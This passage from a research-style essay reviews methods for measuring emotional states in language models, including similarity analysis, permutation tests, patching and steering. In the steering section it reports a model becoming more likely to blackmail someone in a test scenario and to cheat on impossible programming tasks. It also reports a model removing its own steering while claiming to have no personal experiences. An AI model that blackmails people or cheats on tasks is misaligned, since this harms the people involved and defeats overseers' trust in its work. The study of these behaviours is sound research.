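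Noise that adds the same amount to every distance doesn't change the Pearson or rank correlation between matrices, but unequal additions can distort it. If we have only 25 texts for "nostalgic" and 100 for every other emotion, noise adds 200 to each distance that involves "nostalgic" and 80 to the rest, so the model will seem to represent nostalgia as unlike any other emotion. Noise also biases cosine distance upward, which is why short passages looked less alike than long ones in the earlier example.

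Cross-validated distances avoid the bias. We compute the difference between the two emotions separately in two independent sets of texts and take the dot product of the two differences:

d(i, j) = (aᵢ − aⱼ) · (bᵢ − bⱼ)

where a is an average activation from the first set and b is one from the second. The noise in one set is unrelated to the noise in the other, so their products average out to zero, leaving the true squared distance.

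For example, suppose two emotions have the same true activation, but noise makes their difference (0.3, −0.2) in the first set and (−0.1, 0.4) in the second. The ordinary squared distances are 0.13 and 0.17. The cross-validated distance is

0.3 × (−0.1) + (−0.2) × 0.4 = −0.11

When the true distance is zero, an unbiased estimate must sometimes be negative. *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (2016) cites the interpretable zero point of unbiased distances as an advantage over ordinary distances. It also compared measures in simulations and four brain-imaging datasets, and found continuous distances substantially more reliable than classifier accuracy, partly because accuracy can only change in steps. Choi and Weber used classifier accuracy as their distance, which is a reason for caution about their emotion map.

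Cross-validation makes the estimates more variable. With M sets of texts, the part of the variance that comes from multiplying noise by noise grows by a factor of M/(M − 1), so it doubles with two sets but rises by only 11 per cent with ten.

Diedrichsen and colleagues show how much the bias can matter in a simulation with four conditions and no real pattern. They gave neighbouring conditions slightly correlated noise (r = 0.15) and compared two hypotheses. The first grouped condition 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and the second grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The first hypothesis fitted better in 76.8 per cent of the simulations when they used ordinary distances, but in only half when they used cross-validated distances, as expected when there is no real pattern.

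The first hypothesis has the same form as the hypothesis about the fire, which has two passages before the fire and two after it. To cross-validate the fire hypothesis, we need many separate stories with a fire at the same point. Cross-validation won't remove an effect of position, because that effect is the same in every story.

### What a permutation test can show

The entries of a matrix are not independent, because each item contributes to many of them. If the true squared distances are zero and the noise is independent, normal and equally large for every item, the errors in two squared distances that share an item correlate at 0.25.

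Diedrichsen and colleagues estimate these correlations and correct for them when comparing matrices, a step called whitening. If we whiten ordinary squared Euclidean distances and take the cosine between the two matrices, we get the same score as CKA. They recommend whitening cross-validated distances instead. In their simulations with normally distributed noise, this came close to the best possible performance at choosing the right model.

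A permutation test gives a p-value without treating the entries as independent. We keep one matrix fixed and shuffle the item labels in the other, so that each row moves together with its column. This preserves the dependence among the distances but assigns them to the wrong items. We recompute the correlation after each shuffle and count how often it is at least as high as the original.

Having few items limits how strong the result can be. Four items give 6 pairs and 24 relabellings, including the original one, so p can't fall below 1/24, or about 0.042. Nili and colleagues say the test needs at least seven items, because six give only 720 relabellings. Their software requires 20 items.

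The lowest possible p is higher when the hypothesis is about groups. If passages 1 and 2 belong together and so do 3 and 4, exchanging 1 and 2 leaves the grouping unchanged. The 24 relabellings therefore give only three distinct groupings, so p can't be lower than 1/3. With six passages, three on each side of the fire, the minimum is 1/10, and with eight, four on each side, it is 1/35.

Shuffling the passages of one story also has a more basic problem. The test assumes that the passages would be interchangeable if there were no state, but neighbouring passages resemble each other anyway. In the earlier example where similarity fell by a fifth with each step, splitting the six passages at the middle scores higher than any other split into two groups of three. The test would therefore return the lowest possible p-value even though the fire had no influence, and with more passages that value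 could be tiny.

It is better to shuffle what the researcher controls. If we write ten pairs of stories, each with a version that has a fire and a dull version, we can swap the labels "fire" and "dull" within each pair. This gives 1,024 possible arrangements of the labels without changing the order of the passages.

With many items, almost any correlation becomes statistically significant. *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision* (Fang, 2026) trained a small world model, a network that learns to predict how its surroundings change, on data from an agent that wandered at random around an empty room on a grid. Fang sampled 500 of the agent's states, which form 124,750 pairs, and tested whether the network's activations were more similar when the agent faced the same direction in both states.

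At the end of training the correlation was 0.035, which Fang reports as highly significant, with p below 10⁻³⁰. If the pairs were independent, anything above about 0.006 would be significant at the 5 per cent level, but they were far from independent. The room had roughly 40 open cells, based on a larger room in the same study that had 196, about five times as many. With four directions, the agent could be in only about 160 different situations, so many of the 500 samples must have been repeats.

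Even a valid p-value wouldn't show whether the network had learned much about direction. An untrained version scored 0.029, so training added very little. Fang warns against mistaking significance for a large effect and relies mainly on the result for the agent's position, where the correlation was 0.144 after training.

### Rival explanations for the same pattern

Most hypothesis matrices will correlate with a model's activations to some extent, so *Statistical inference on representational geometries* warns against treating a significant correlation as support for one particular hypothesis. To conclude that a pattern reflects the girl's grief, we have to show that grief explains distances that other plausible causes don't.

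We can do this by making a matrix for each explanation and entering them all in one regression:

distance = b₀ + b₁ state + b₂ topic + b₃ wording + b₄ position + error

The state and topic entries are 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, as before. The wording entry could be the distance between the two passages' word counts, and the position entry could be the number of tokens between the passages. The coefficient b₁ estimates how much further apart two passages are when their states differ but their topic, wording and relative position are the same. A partial correlation controls for other variables in a similar way. *Natural scenes reveal diverse representations of 2D and 3D body pose*, for example, removed the contribution of control matrices before correlating the matrix of interest with brain activity.

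In the first experiment of *Structure Before Collapse*, for example, small transformers learned to name a combination of colour and shape, such as "red circle", from inputs such as "dark red" and "small circle". Two colours and four shapes gave eight possible labels. One hypothesis matrix recorded how many of the two attributes each pair of inputs shared, and the other recorded only whether the pair had the same label.

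With equal numbers of inputs per label, these two matrices correlate at about 0.71. A network that kept the eight labels equally far apart, without representing which of them share a colour, would therefore still score about 0.71 on the attribute matrix. Someone who tested only that hypothesis would probably take the score as evidence that the network represents shared colour.

The researchers correlated each matrix with the activations separately, then repeated the attribute test without the pairs that had the same label. In a network that represents only labels, all the remaining pairs are equally far apart, so the attribute matrix can't explain any differences between them. The attribute pattern was still there early in training. As training went on, the overall match with attributes declined and the match with labels rose. We could run the same check on emotions by leaving out pairs of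 texts with the same emotion and testing whether grief is still closer to guilt than to joy.

A regression removes only what its matrices describe. If the topic matrix distinguishes hospitals from schools but ignores smoke, any similarity between passages that mention smoke may count towards the state. If every grieving passage takes place in a hospital and every happy one in a school, the state and topic matrices are identical, so no calculation can separate their effects. The texts therefore need to include grieving and happy passages in both places.

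A result may also come from the input and the architecture rather than from training, and testing an untrained network shows how much of it does. In Fang's experiment, a linear classifier could identify the agent's direction from the untrained network's activations 55 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by guessing. Training raised this to 65 per cent, so about three quarters of the improvement over guessing was present before training.

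Training also improved the classifier by ten percentage points but hardly changed how well the similarity pattern matched direction. As in Keeman's experiment, weighted sums captured information that overall similarity mostly missed.

### Predicting what the measure has not seen

A hypothesis with adjustable parts, such as the regression above, should also predict new data. To test this, we have to hold out whole items, not just some of the pairs. If we fit the regression to the distance between grief and guilt and test it on the distance between grief and joy, grief is in both the fitting data and the test data.

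This uses up data quickly. For 40 or more conditions, *Statistical inference on representational geometries* uses five groups, each used once as the test set. With 40 emotions, each group of eight has 28 pairs, so only 140 of the 780 pairs are used for testing, because the rest connect emotions in different groups.

Xing and colleagues compared emotion vectors from stories with emotion vectors from images. Within the same model, the two vectors for an emotion had a cosine of only 0.15 to 0.31. The researchers then held out each of the six emotions in turn, found the rotation (allowing reflections) that best matched the other five story vectors to their image vectors, and applied it to the held-out story vector. The average cosine for held-out emotions was 0.29 to 0.53 with one collection of photographed faces and both kinds of generated image.

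They shuffled the emotion labels 500 times and repeated the whole procedure each time to estimate what chance would produce. All 27 comparisons with those three image sources were more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average. With the other photograph collection, the held-out cosines were only 0.08 to 0.21, and just four of nine comparisons reached that threshold.

The sixth emotion was not completely unseen, because the researchers had subtracted the average over all six emotions from every vector. Before they rescaled the vectors to length 1, the six added up to zero, so any five determined the sixth. The shuffled sets have the same property, so it can't be the only reason the correct labels did better. Still, computing the average from the five training emotions alone would be cleaner.

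The method of fitting the rotation may also have raised the held-out score. Five pairs of vectors can't determine a rotation in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the researchers chose the solution that changed the other directions as little as possible. If the story and image vectors for an emotion already resembled each other, some of that resemblance could carry over into the held-out score, and shuffling the labels would mostly remove it. Their comparison between two separately trained models is stronger evidence, because the cosines started near zero and the held-out scores still averaged 0.31.

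A test also needs to include ordinary cases, not only the texts or images with the highest readings, because a method's high readings can be right even if it misses most instances of a state. Of the 50 images that most resembled one model's disgust vector, 80 per cent showed disgust. But when the researchers used the six vectors to classify every image, they correctly identified only 34 per cent of the disgusted faces.

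### A proposed comparison of pattern and strength

These methods could be combined to test whether the similarity pattern reveals a lasting state better than activation strength does. No one has run the study proposed below.

We would use openings of equal length for six states: grief, fear, anger, joy, pride and calm. Three writers would produce 60 openings for each state, using the same 20 settings, so that each setting, such as a hospital or a school, is equally common in all six. After each opening, the model would read a neutral 4,000-token passage about a street. We would use several such passages and pair each equally often with every state.

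The model would then read the same words at the same positions after an opening about a fire as after one about a wedding. We would take readings 50, 200, 1,000 and 4,000 tokens after the opening. At each distance, we would also continue a copy of the text with a sentence about the main character, such as "She waited by the gate." A signal that returns when it is relevant might be absent at a word in the shared text, such as "bus", but present at "She".

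Since the words after the opening are identical, any difference between the states at "bus" must have come from the opening through attention. That difference could still reflect only what the openings were about, so the test needs an untrained copy of the model as a baseline. Even random attention mixes some information from earlier tokens into later ones, which might be enough to separate openings with different vocabulary.

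At each chosen token, we would subtract the same fixed average activation and take three readings:

| Reading | How it identifies grief |
|---|---|
| One strength | High activation strength along the "grief" vector |
| All strengths | A list of strengths close to the average list for known grief texts, by Euclidean distance |
| Anchor profile | A list of cosines that correlates highly with the average profile for known grief texts |

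An anchor profile uses many concepts while a single strength uses one, so a profile might do better just because it has more information. The second reading, the list of all strengths, makes the comparison fairer because it uses the same concepts as the profile but keeps their overall scale. If the profile does better than that list, ignoring the scale probably helped.

We could add a fourth reading from the dissimilarity matrix of a fixed set of test sentences, with each sentence added to a separate copy of the text. This would show whether the relations among the sentences contain information that the concept vectors don't.

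The test texts should have settings and writers that were not in the training texts. We would train each reading again at every distance to see whether the activations still contain information about the state. We would also train it only at 50 tokens and test it at 4,000 to see whether it still means the same thing at the longer distance. This second test matters more for following a state through a story.

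We also need texts in which the state changes. In some of the grief stories, a short passage halfway through would reveal that the brother is alive. In matched versions, a passage of the same length would give unimportant news. Both versions would then continue with the same neutral text. A valid reading should change after the news about the brother and stay roughly the same after the unimportant news.

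To check that there is a state to detect, we would give the model separate copies of the text and ask it to write the main character's next line. If its answers no longer depend on the opening, we would not count the lack of a reading as a failure of the measure.

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| After training at 50 tokens, the profile still identifies the state at 4,000 and the list of strengths does not | The pattern |
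| One strength does as well as the lists | Strength, because it is simpler |
| Both lists do equally well, and better than one strength | Using many concepts, whether or not we ignore their scale |
| The strengths identify the state and the profile does not | Strength |
| Every reading fails at "bus" and succeeds at "She" | Neither, but it would suggest a signal that returns when relevant |
| A reading works only when we train it again at each distance | Neither as a fixed measure, because its meaning changes along the text |

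The first result is likely if a signal fades evenly across concepts. The fourth could happen if all the emotions rise together, or if noise overwhelms what is left of the pattern.

When we compare measures, we have to count both missed changes and false alarms. If we chose the measure that changes least, we could end up with one like the map of the 171 emotion vectors, which would be exactly the same before and after the news about the brother. It would never raise a false alarm, but it would also never detect a change, and it would identify the state no better than guessing.

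The openings are the independent units, so reading 1,000 tokens after each of 360 openings doesn't give 360,000 independent observations. To test whether one reading beats chance, we could shuffle the state labels among openings with the same setting and writer. To compare two readings, we would resample the openings in groups by setting and compute the difference between the two scores each time. Shuffling labels wouldn't work for this comparison because, as Nili and colleagues point out, it simulates a case where neither reading is related to the target, whereas we want to know whether both are equally related to it.

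Researchers should fix the layers, tokens and concept vectors before looking at the test texts. Testing six states would support a conclusion only about those six. A claim about emotional states in general would need many more, and the simulations in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* suggest that about 40 is a reasonable target.

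## Testing whether the pattern affects what the model does

A reading can pass all these tests and still describe something the model never uses. Suppose an activation has two entries, and the later layers use only the first. If the second entry is 1 after a sad text and −1 after a happy one, we can use it to identify the sad texts perfectly, and a dissimilarity matrix may group them together. But we could set that entry to any value without changing the output.

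To find out whether the model uses a pattern, we have to change the activations and see what happens to the output. Steering adds a chosen vector to an activation, but the result can be one that no text would produce. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run, such as a run on a different story. This avoids the problem with steering if the replacement comes straight from a real run, but it replaces the whole activation, so we can't tell which part mattered.

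### Patching in a change of instruction

In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) used patching to test geometry and behaviour together. They gave models the same material with two different questions. For example, three language models read 1,920 short stories covering eight emotions and eight topics, with either "What topic is this text about?" or "What emotion does this text express?" They also tested three models that take images as well as text. In the late layers, the similarity pattern matched the grouping that the question asked about, such as topic or emotion.

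They then looked for a map that turns the activation at the last token of the prompt after the first question into the corresponding activation after the second. They fitted five kinds of map, each more flexible than the one before, on four fifths of the items. For the remaining items, they ran the model with the first question, replaced the activation at one layer with the mapped one, and let the model answer.

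In the table, x is the activation and a and b are vectors. Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, c is a single number, D scales each axis separately, M is any matrix, and g is a small neural network.

| Map | Formula | Similarity pattern | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | x + b | Order of distances unchanged | Already move towards the second question |
| Rotation and overall scaling | b + c(x − a)Q | Order of distances unchanged | Closer |
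| Rotation and separate scaling of each axis | b + (x − a)QD | Somewhat closer to the second question's | Closer still |
| Affine | b + (x − a)M | Nearly recovered | Closer still |
| Nonlinear | b + g(x − a) | Slightly closer than affine | Closest |

The shift alone changed many answers, even though it leaves Euclidean distances unchanged. It also accounted for the largest share of the change in the activations. The answers differed most clearly between the shift and all the more flexible maps, including the rotation.

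A similarity matrix may not reflect differences that change a model's answers. In one set of examples, an image model received photographs with the question "What is the capital of France?" and answered "Paris". Cheng and Kriegeskorte then patched in activations mapped towards those for "How many people are in this image?" With the shift, the model answered "two" for almost every example photograph. With the rotation, its answer matched the number it gave with a real activation from the second question in five of seven cases. The order of distances among the photographs was the same in both conditions, so a rank correlation between matrices couldn't distinguish them.

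The affine map is better evidence that the pattern affects the answers, because it was the first map to nearly recover the second question's geometry, and the answers improved too. But a more flexible map also puts each activation closer to its own target, which could improve the answers even if the model doesn't use the relations among activations. To separate these explanations, we would need maps that miss their targets by the same amount but preserve the pattern to different degrees.

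Cheng and Kriegeskorte patched one layer at one token after fairly short prompts, so their experiment tests how an instruction takes effect but not whether a state lasts.

### Imposing a new order on the days of the week

Instructions can also rearrange a pattern that the model learned in training. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told models that the days of the week had a new order, such as one beginning "Wednesday, Monday", and that the normal order didn't apply. For each day they asked 36 questions, such as which day comes three steps after it, and averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt. They centred the seven averages, computed the cosine distances between them, and correlated these with distances around the new weekly cycle.

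In the largest model, Gemma-4 31B, the correlation was 0.87 with the new order and −0.03 with the ordinary one. The correlation was also higher with the new order when the prompt merely mentioned a day, but by a smaller margin. When the instructions described a family tree instead of a cycle, the same seven days separated by their depth in the tree.

In Park and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the ordinary weekly cycle continued to dominate. They taught the new order through long sequences of examples, while David and Fomin stated it as a rule and read the activations at a later point in the processing. David and Fomin suggest that these differences explain the disagreement, but they didn't vary them one at a time.

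Across eight models, how well the similarity pattern matched the new order had a rank correlation of 0.83 with accuracy on one-step questions, such as which day follows Monday. This is the most direct evidence so far that a similarity score can correlate with better performance. However, larger models tend to do better on both measures, and David and Fomin acknowledge that the correlation isn't independent of size. The result also doesn't show that a given model answers better when its pattern is clearer.

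There are also exceptions. Gemma-4 E4B, a small model, matched the new order slightly better than Qwen-3.5 27B did (0.72 versus 0.67). Yet of the two, only Qwen answered every one-step question correctly.

The models also could not use everything that an observer could read from their activations. Gemma-4 31B had the clearest cycle of all, but it got only 57 per cent of questions of one to six steps right when it had to answer immediately. It got them all right when it worked through the order one step at a time. The whole cycle was visible in its activations before it answered, but it could apparently use only the next link reliably.

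In the patching test, the model is asked which day follows a given day, and that day's activation is replaced with another day's. For example, if the question is about Friday and the new activation comes from Wednesday, the model should answer "Thursday" under the ordinary order and "Monday" under the new order. In Gemma-4 31B, patching at the most effective layer produced the predicted answer in essentially every case with both orders. Patching in a random vector of the same length produced it only at chance level. Both results were this clear in only three of the larger models.

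David and Fomin take this as evidence that the model uses the map. I think it supports only the narrower claim that the model uses the day's identity and applies whichever order the prompt gives. The list of days was still in the prompt, so the model could have found "Wednesday" there and read off the next item without any circular arrangement. They also patched the token for the day, where the pattern still followed the ordinary week, but measured the new cycle at the end of the prompt. They say their test doesn't identify which geometric direction has the effect. A stronger test would be to move the last activation along the new cycle and check whether the answer changes to match.

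### Angles and norms in the late layers

If an activation's direction affects the output more than its length does, that would favour measures such as cosine similarity. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, tested this in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used a thousand short and a thousand long passages from Wikipedia and recorded the activation at the fourth token from the end, which was usually a different word in each passage. For every pair of passages, they compared the distance between the activations with how much the model's next-token probabilities differed.

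In roughly the last third of the layers, activations separated by smaller angles tended to produce more similar predictions. Euclidean distance had no stable relationship with the predictions. Unlike angle, Euclidean distance depends on the activations' norms, so the norms must have varied in a way that didn't match the predictions. When the researchers shuffled the words in the passages, the relationship between angle and predictions was no longer consistent.

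They infer from how the norms varied that norms carry information about the token and its context, but they didn't identify that information. When they compared the same token, a full stop, across passages, Euclidean distance tracked the predictions too.

The researchers then changed direction and norm separately, trying to move the models' answers to 144 prompts such as "Four months from March is" towards another month. Turning the last token's activation towards the average direction for that month, with its norm unchanged, worked in the late layers. Changing only the norm failed in every layer.

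The final step of a language model explains most of this. If h is the last activation and W is the matrix that turns it into scores for each possible token, then

scores = W h = ‖h‖ W (h / ‖h‖)

Doubling the norm doubles every score. If the only two possible words have scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. After doubling, they are 0.88 and 0.12, so the same word is still the most likely, but its probability is higher. In these three models, another normalisation comes just before this step and removes most of that effect.

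This is evidence against using the norm, but not against using activation strength, because turning an activation towards "sad" also raises its "sad" strength. Dividing every strength by the norm might help in the late layers, but the experiment didn't compare one concept with many.

It also gives a reason not to look for a state only in the late layers, where the angles mostly reflect what the model will write next. If the sentence about the bus continues much the same way after the fire story as after a dull one, the two activations at "bus" might be close together in those layers even if they differ in earlier ones.

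### Steering with single emotion vectors

The best evidence that activation strength affects what the model does comes from Sofroniew and colleagues. They steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with single emotion vectors and found that vectors for positive emotions generally made an activity more attractive to the model, while those for hostile emotions made it less attractive. Steering toward "desperate" also made the model more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario and to cheat on impossible programming tasks, while steering toward "calm" made both less likely.

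Nobody has shown that changing a similarity pattern while keeping the strengths the same affects such choices. Jeong's two models had matching emotion maps but behaved in nearly opposite ways, which also suggests that we can infer little about behaviour from the map alone.

However, steering with one vector doesn't change only one strength. If we add an amount α along the unit vector u, the strength for another emotion k changes by

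α (u · vₖ) / ‖vₖ‖

which is α times the cosine between the two emotions. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" are nearly parallel in Hollowell's map, so adding 10 to the strength of one adds almost 10 to the other. Steering therefore changes all 171 strengths in proportion to one row of the similarity matrix. We couldn't change just one of them if we tried, because the 171 vectors add up to zero, so raising one strength always changes at least one other. The results show that these directions matter, but they don't show whether a single strength describes the model's condition better than the whole list.

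Steering also doesn't show that a lasting state was present beforehand. An injection of adrenaline raises a person's heart rate whether or not they were frightened. Adding the "desperate" vector at every token creates a constant signal, whereas the readings on ordinary text mostly followed the emotion relevant at each point in the text.

To test whether a signal that is already there has an effect, we have to remove it. Suppose the "sad" strength at some token is s₀ after a dull story and higher after the fire. We can set it to s₀ with

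a′ = a + (s₀ − a · u) u

where a is the activation after the fire and u is the "sad" vector rescaled to length 1. If the girl's next line then becomes less sad, the extra strength was contributing to it. If nothing changes, the model might have the same information in other directions or at other tokens, so we would have to repeat the test there. Simply subtracting a large amount of "sad" is a weaker test, because it may push the activation well below its ordinary value and create a different signal.

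### A trace that outlasts the steering

Steering can also show whether an earlier change in strength affects later behaviour. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested this in seven open models. They made a valence vector by taking the average activation for passages about positive states, such as contentment and relief, and subtracting the average for passages about negative states, such as distress and dread. Each model then wrote six short passages about each of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", and chose which place to continue in.

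In the most informative version of the experiment, the model first wrote all the passages without steering. The researchers then had it reread the finished text, steering it only during the passages about one zone and switching the steering off before it made its choice. The visible words were the same in every condition, so any difference in the choice had to come from the stored keys and values.

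They measured the preference as

log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each name. In OLMo-2-32B, the preference for the steered zone rose steadily with positive steering and fell with negative steering. Five of the seven models showed a robust effect. Random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects, and asking which zone to avoid reversed the result.

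This is good evidence that changing an activation at one point can affect a choice many tokens later without leaving a trace in the text. Such an effect is one of the three ways the fire might still matter at the end of the story. However, the researchers inserted the signal themselves, and a dozen short passages are much less text than four thousand words.

The trace may also be more a memory about a place than a condition of the model. Steering passages about visits by a woman called Maya affected the model's choice about as much as steering passages about its own visits, with the ratio of the two effects between 0.99 and 1.08 in the three models tested. Steering also changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the value attaches mainly to the zone. If the trace were a more general state, it should also affect choices unrelated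 to the zones. We could check this by asking the model to continue an unrelated story after the steered passages.

They also ran the experiment on earlier versions of OLMo-2-32B. The valence vectors from all stages of training pointed in nearly the same direction, but the hidden trace had little effect on the base model's choices. The effect appeared mainly during direct preference optimisation, a stage that trains a model to favour the better of two answers. An observer may therefore be able to read the signal in a model before it affects the model's choices much. But the valence of the visible text also had little effect on the base model's choices, so that model may just have been bad at choosing between zones.

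### Asking the model about its state

Mood ratings are a standard measure in human psychology, and asking a model for them is one possible way to decide whether strength or pattern is the better reading. But a model's words and behaviour may disagree. In another of Berg and Kaiser's experiments, OLMo-2-32B could use a tool to remove steering. It did so on about 35 per cent of turns with strong negative steering, compared with about 7 per cent with random vectors. In one transcript, it used the tool in the same turn in which it wrote that it had no personal experiences.

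Martorell (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, tested models' numeric ratings of their own states. Small models held forty conversations of ten turns each with a simulated user. After each turn, Martorell asked a separate copy to rate, for example, how happy it was from 0 to 9. He also measured activation strength along a matching direction, such as sad to happy, during the model's previous reply, before he asked for the rating. He derived this direction from contrasting responses.

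The most probable number was nearly always one of a few values, so Martorell used the average of all ten numbers weighted by their probabilities:

rating = Σ i P(i)

If a model gives 7 a probability of 0.9 and 8 a probability of 0.1, the rating is 7.1. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the rating is 7.4, although the model would answer "7" both times.

In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, these ratings had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 with the strengths measured before the question in Llama-3.2-3B, and steering along a direction changed the rating as expected. A revision from October covers more models and reaches a much less favourable conclusion. The ratings correlated only weakly with strengths measured before the question and more strongly with those measured after it, but the question moved the activations along the directions being measured. The stronger correlation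 may also be partly circular, because the activations after the question come from the same computation that produces the rating.

The ratings weren't specific either. In six of seven models, they were on average more closely related to the strongest of the three other directions than to their own. That comparison is slightly biased against the models, since the largest of three noisy associations tends to be high by chance. But the model's rating of itself was almost as closely related to its rating of the user as to its rating of "the assistant", which is arguably another name for the model. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, weren't more accurate about the state before the question.

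Self-reports would therefore be a poor way to choose between strength and pattern as measures. Ratings of different concepts tended to rise and fall together, while the strengths measured before the question did not. A measure that blended all the emotions into general positivity might agree better with the ratings even if it were worse at distinguishing fear from grief. Martorell also measured only single strengths, so we can't tell from his results how well an anchor profile would match the ratings. If researchers use ratings, they should take the activations from a copy of the text without the question.

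### Changing the output or reorganising the processing

In June 2026, the psychologist James Gross and co-authors raised a more basic objection to evidence from steering, arguing that changing a model's output does not amount to the reorganised processing that marks an emotional state. On this view, even if steering with a vector reliably makes blackmail more likely, that is not evidence of desperation.

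I find this convincing as an objection to calling the result an emotional state. It matters less for predicting or preventing blackmail, because a direction that changes the blackmail rate is useful whatever we call it. The objection also sets a higher standard than the definition of a state used here, which requires only a lasting effect on later processing. But even by that definition, a change in one answer isn't enough to show a state, since a memory about Zone K7 could produce it.

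Similarity patterns are more useful as a test of whether the fire reorganises the model's processing. If it does, the relations among later sentences should change, even for sentences unrelated to the fire. "The engine started", for example, might move closer to sentences about danger. But a changed pattern isn't sufficient evidence of an emotional state either, because asking "What emotion does this text express?" also changes the pattern, as does giving the weekdays a new order.

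We could test this in the story of the fire with the maps from Cheng and Kriegeskorte. We would add the same neutral sentences to the fire story and the dull one, fit each kind of map from the dull story's activations to the fire story's, and patch the results into new runs of the dull story. If the shift alone made the model continue as it does after the fire, a change in strength would be enough to explain the behaviour. If only the affine map did so, the relations among the activations would be a more plausible explanation, but we would still have to check that the map wasn't just placing each activation more accurately. Fifty sentences would be too few, because an affine map between activations with 4,096 entries has almost 17 million numbers to fit.
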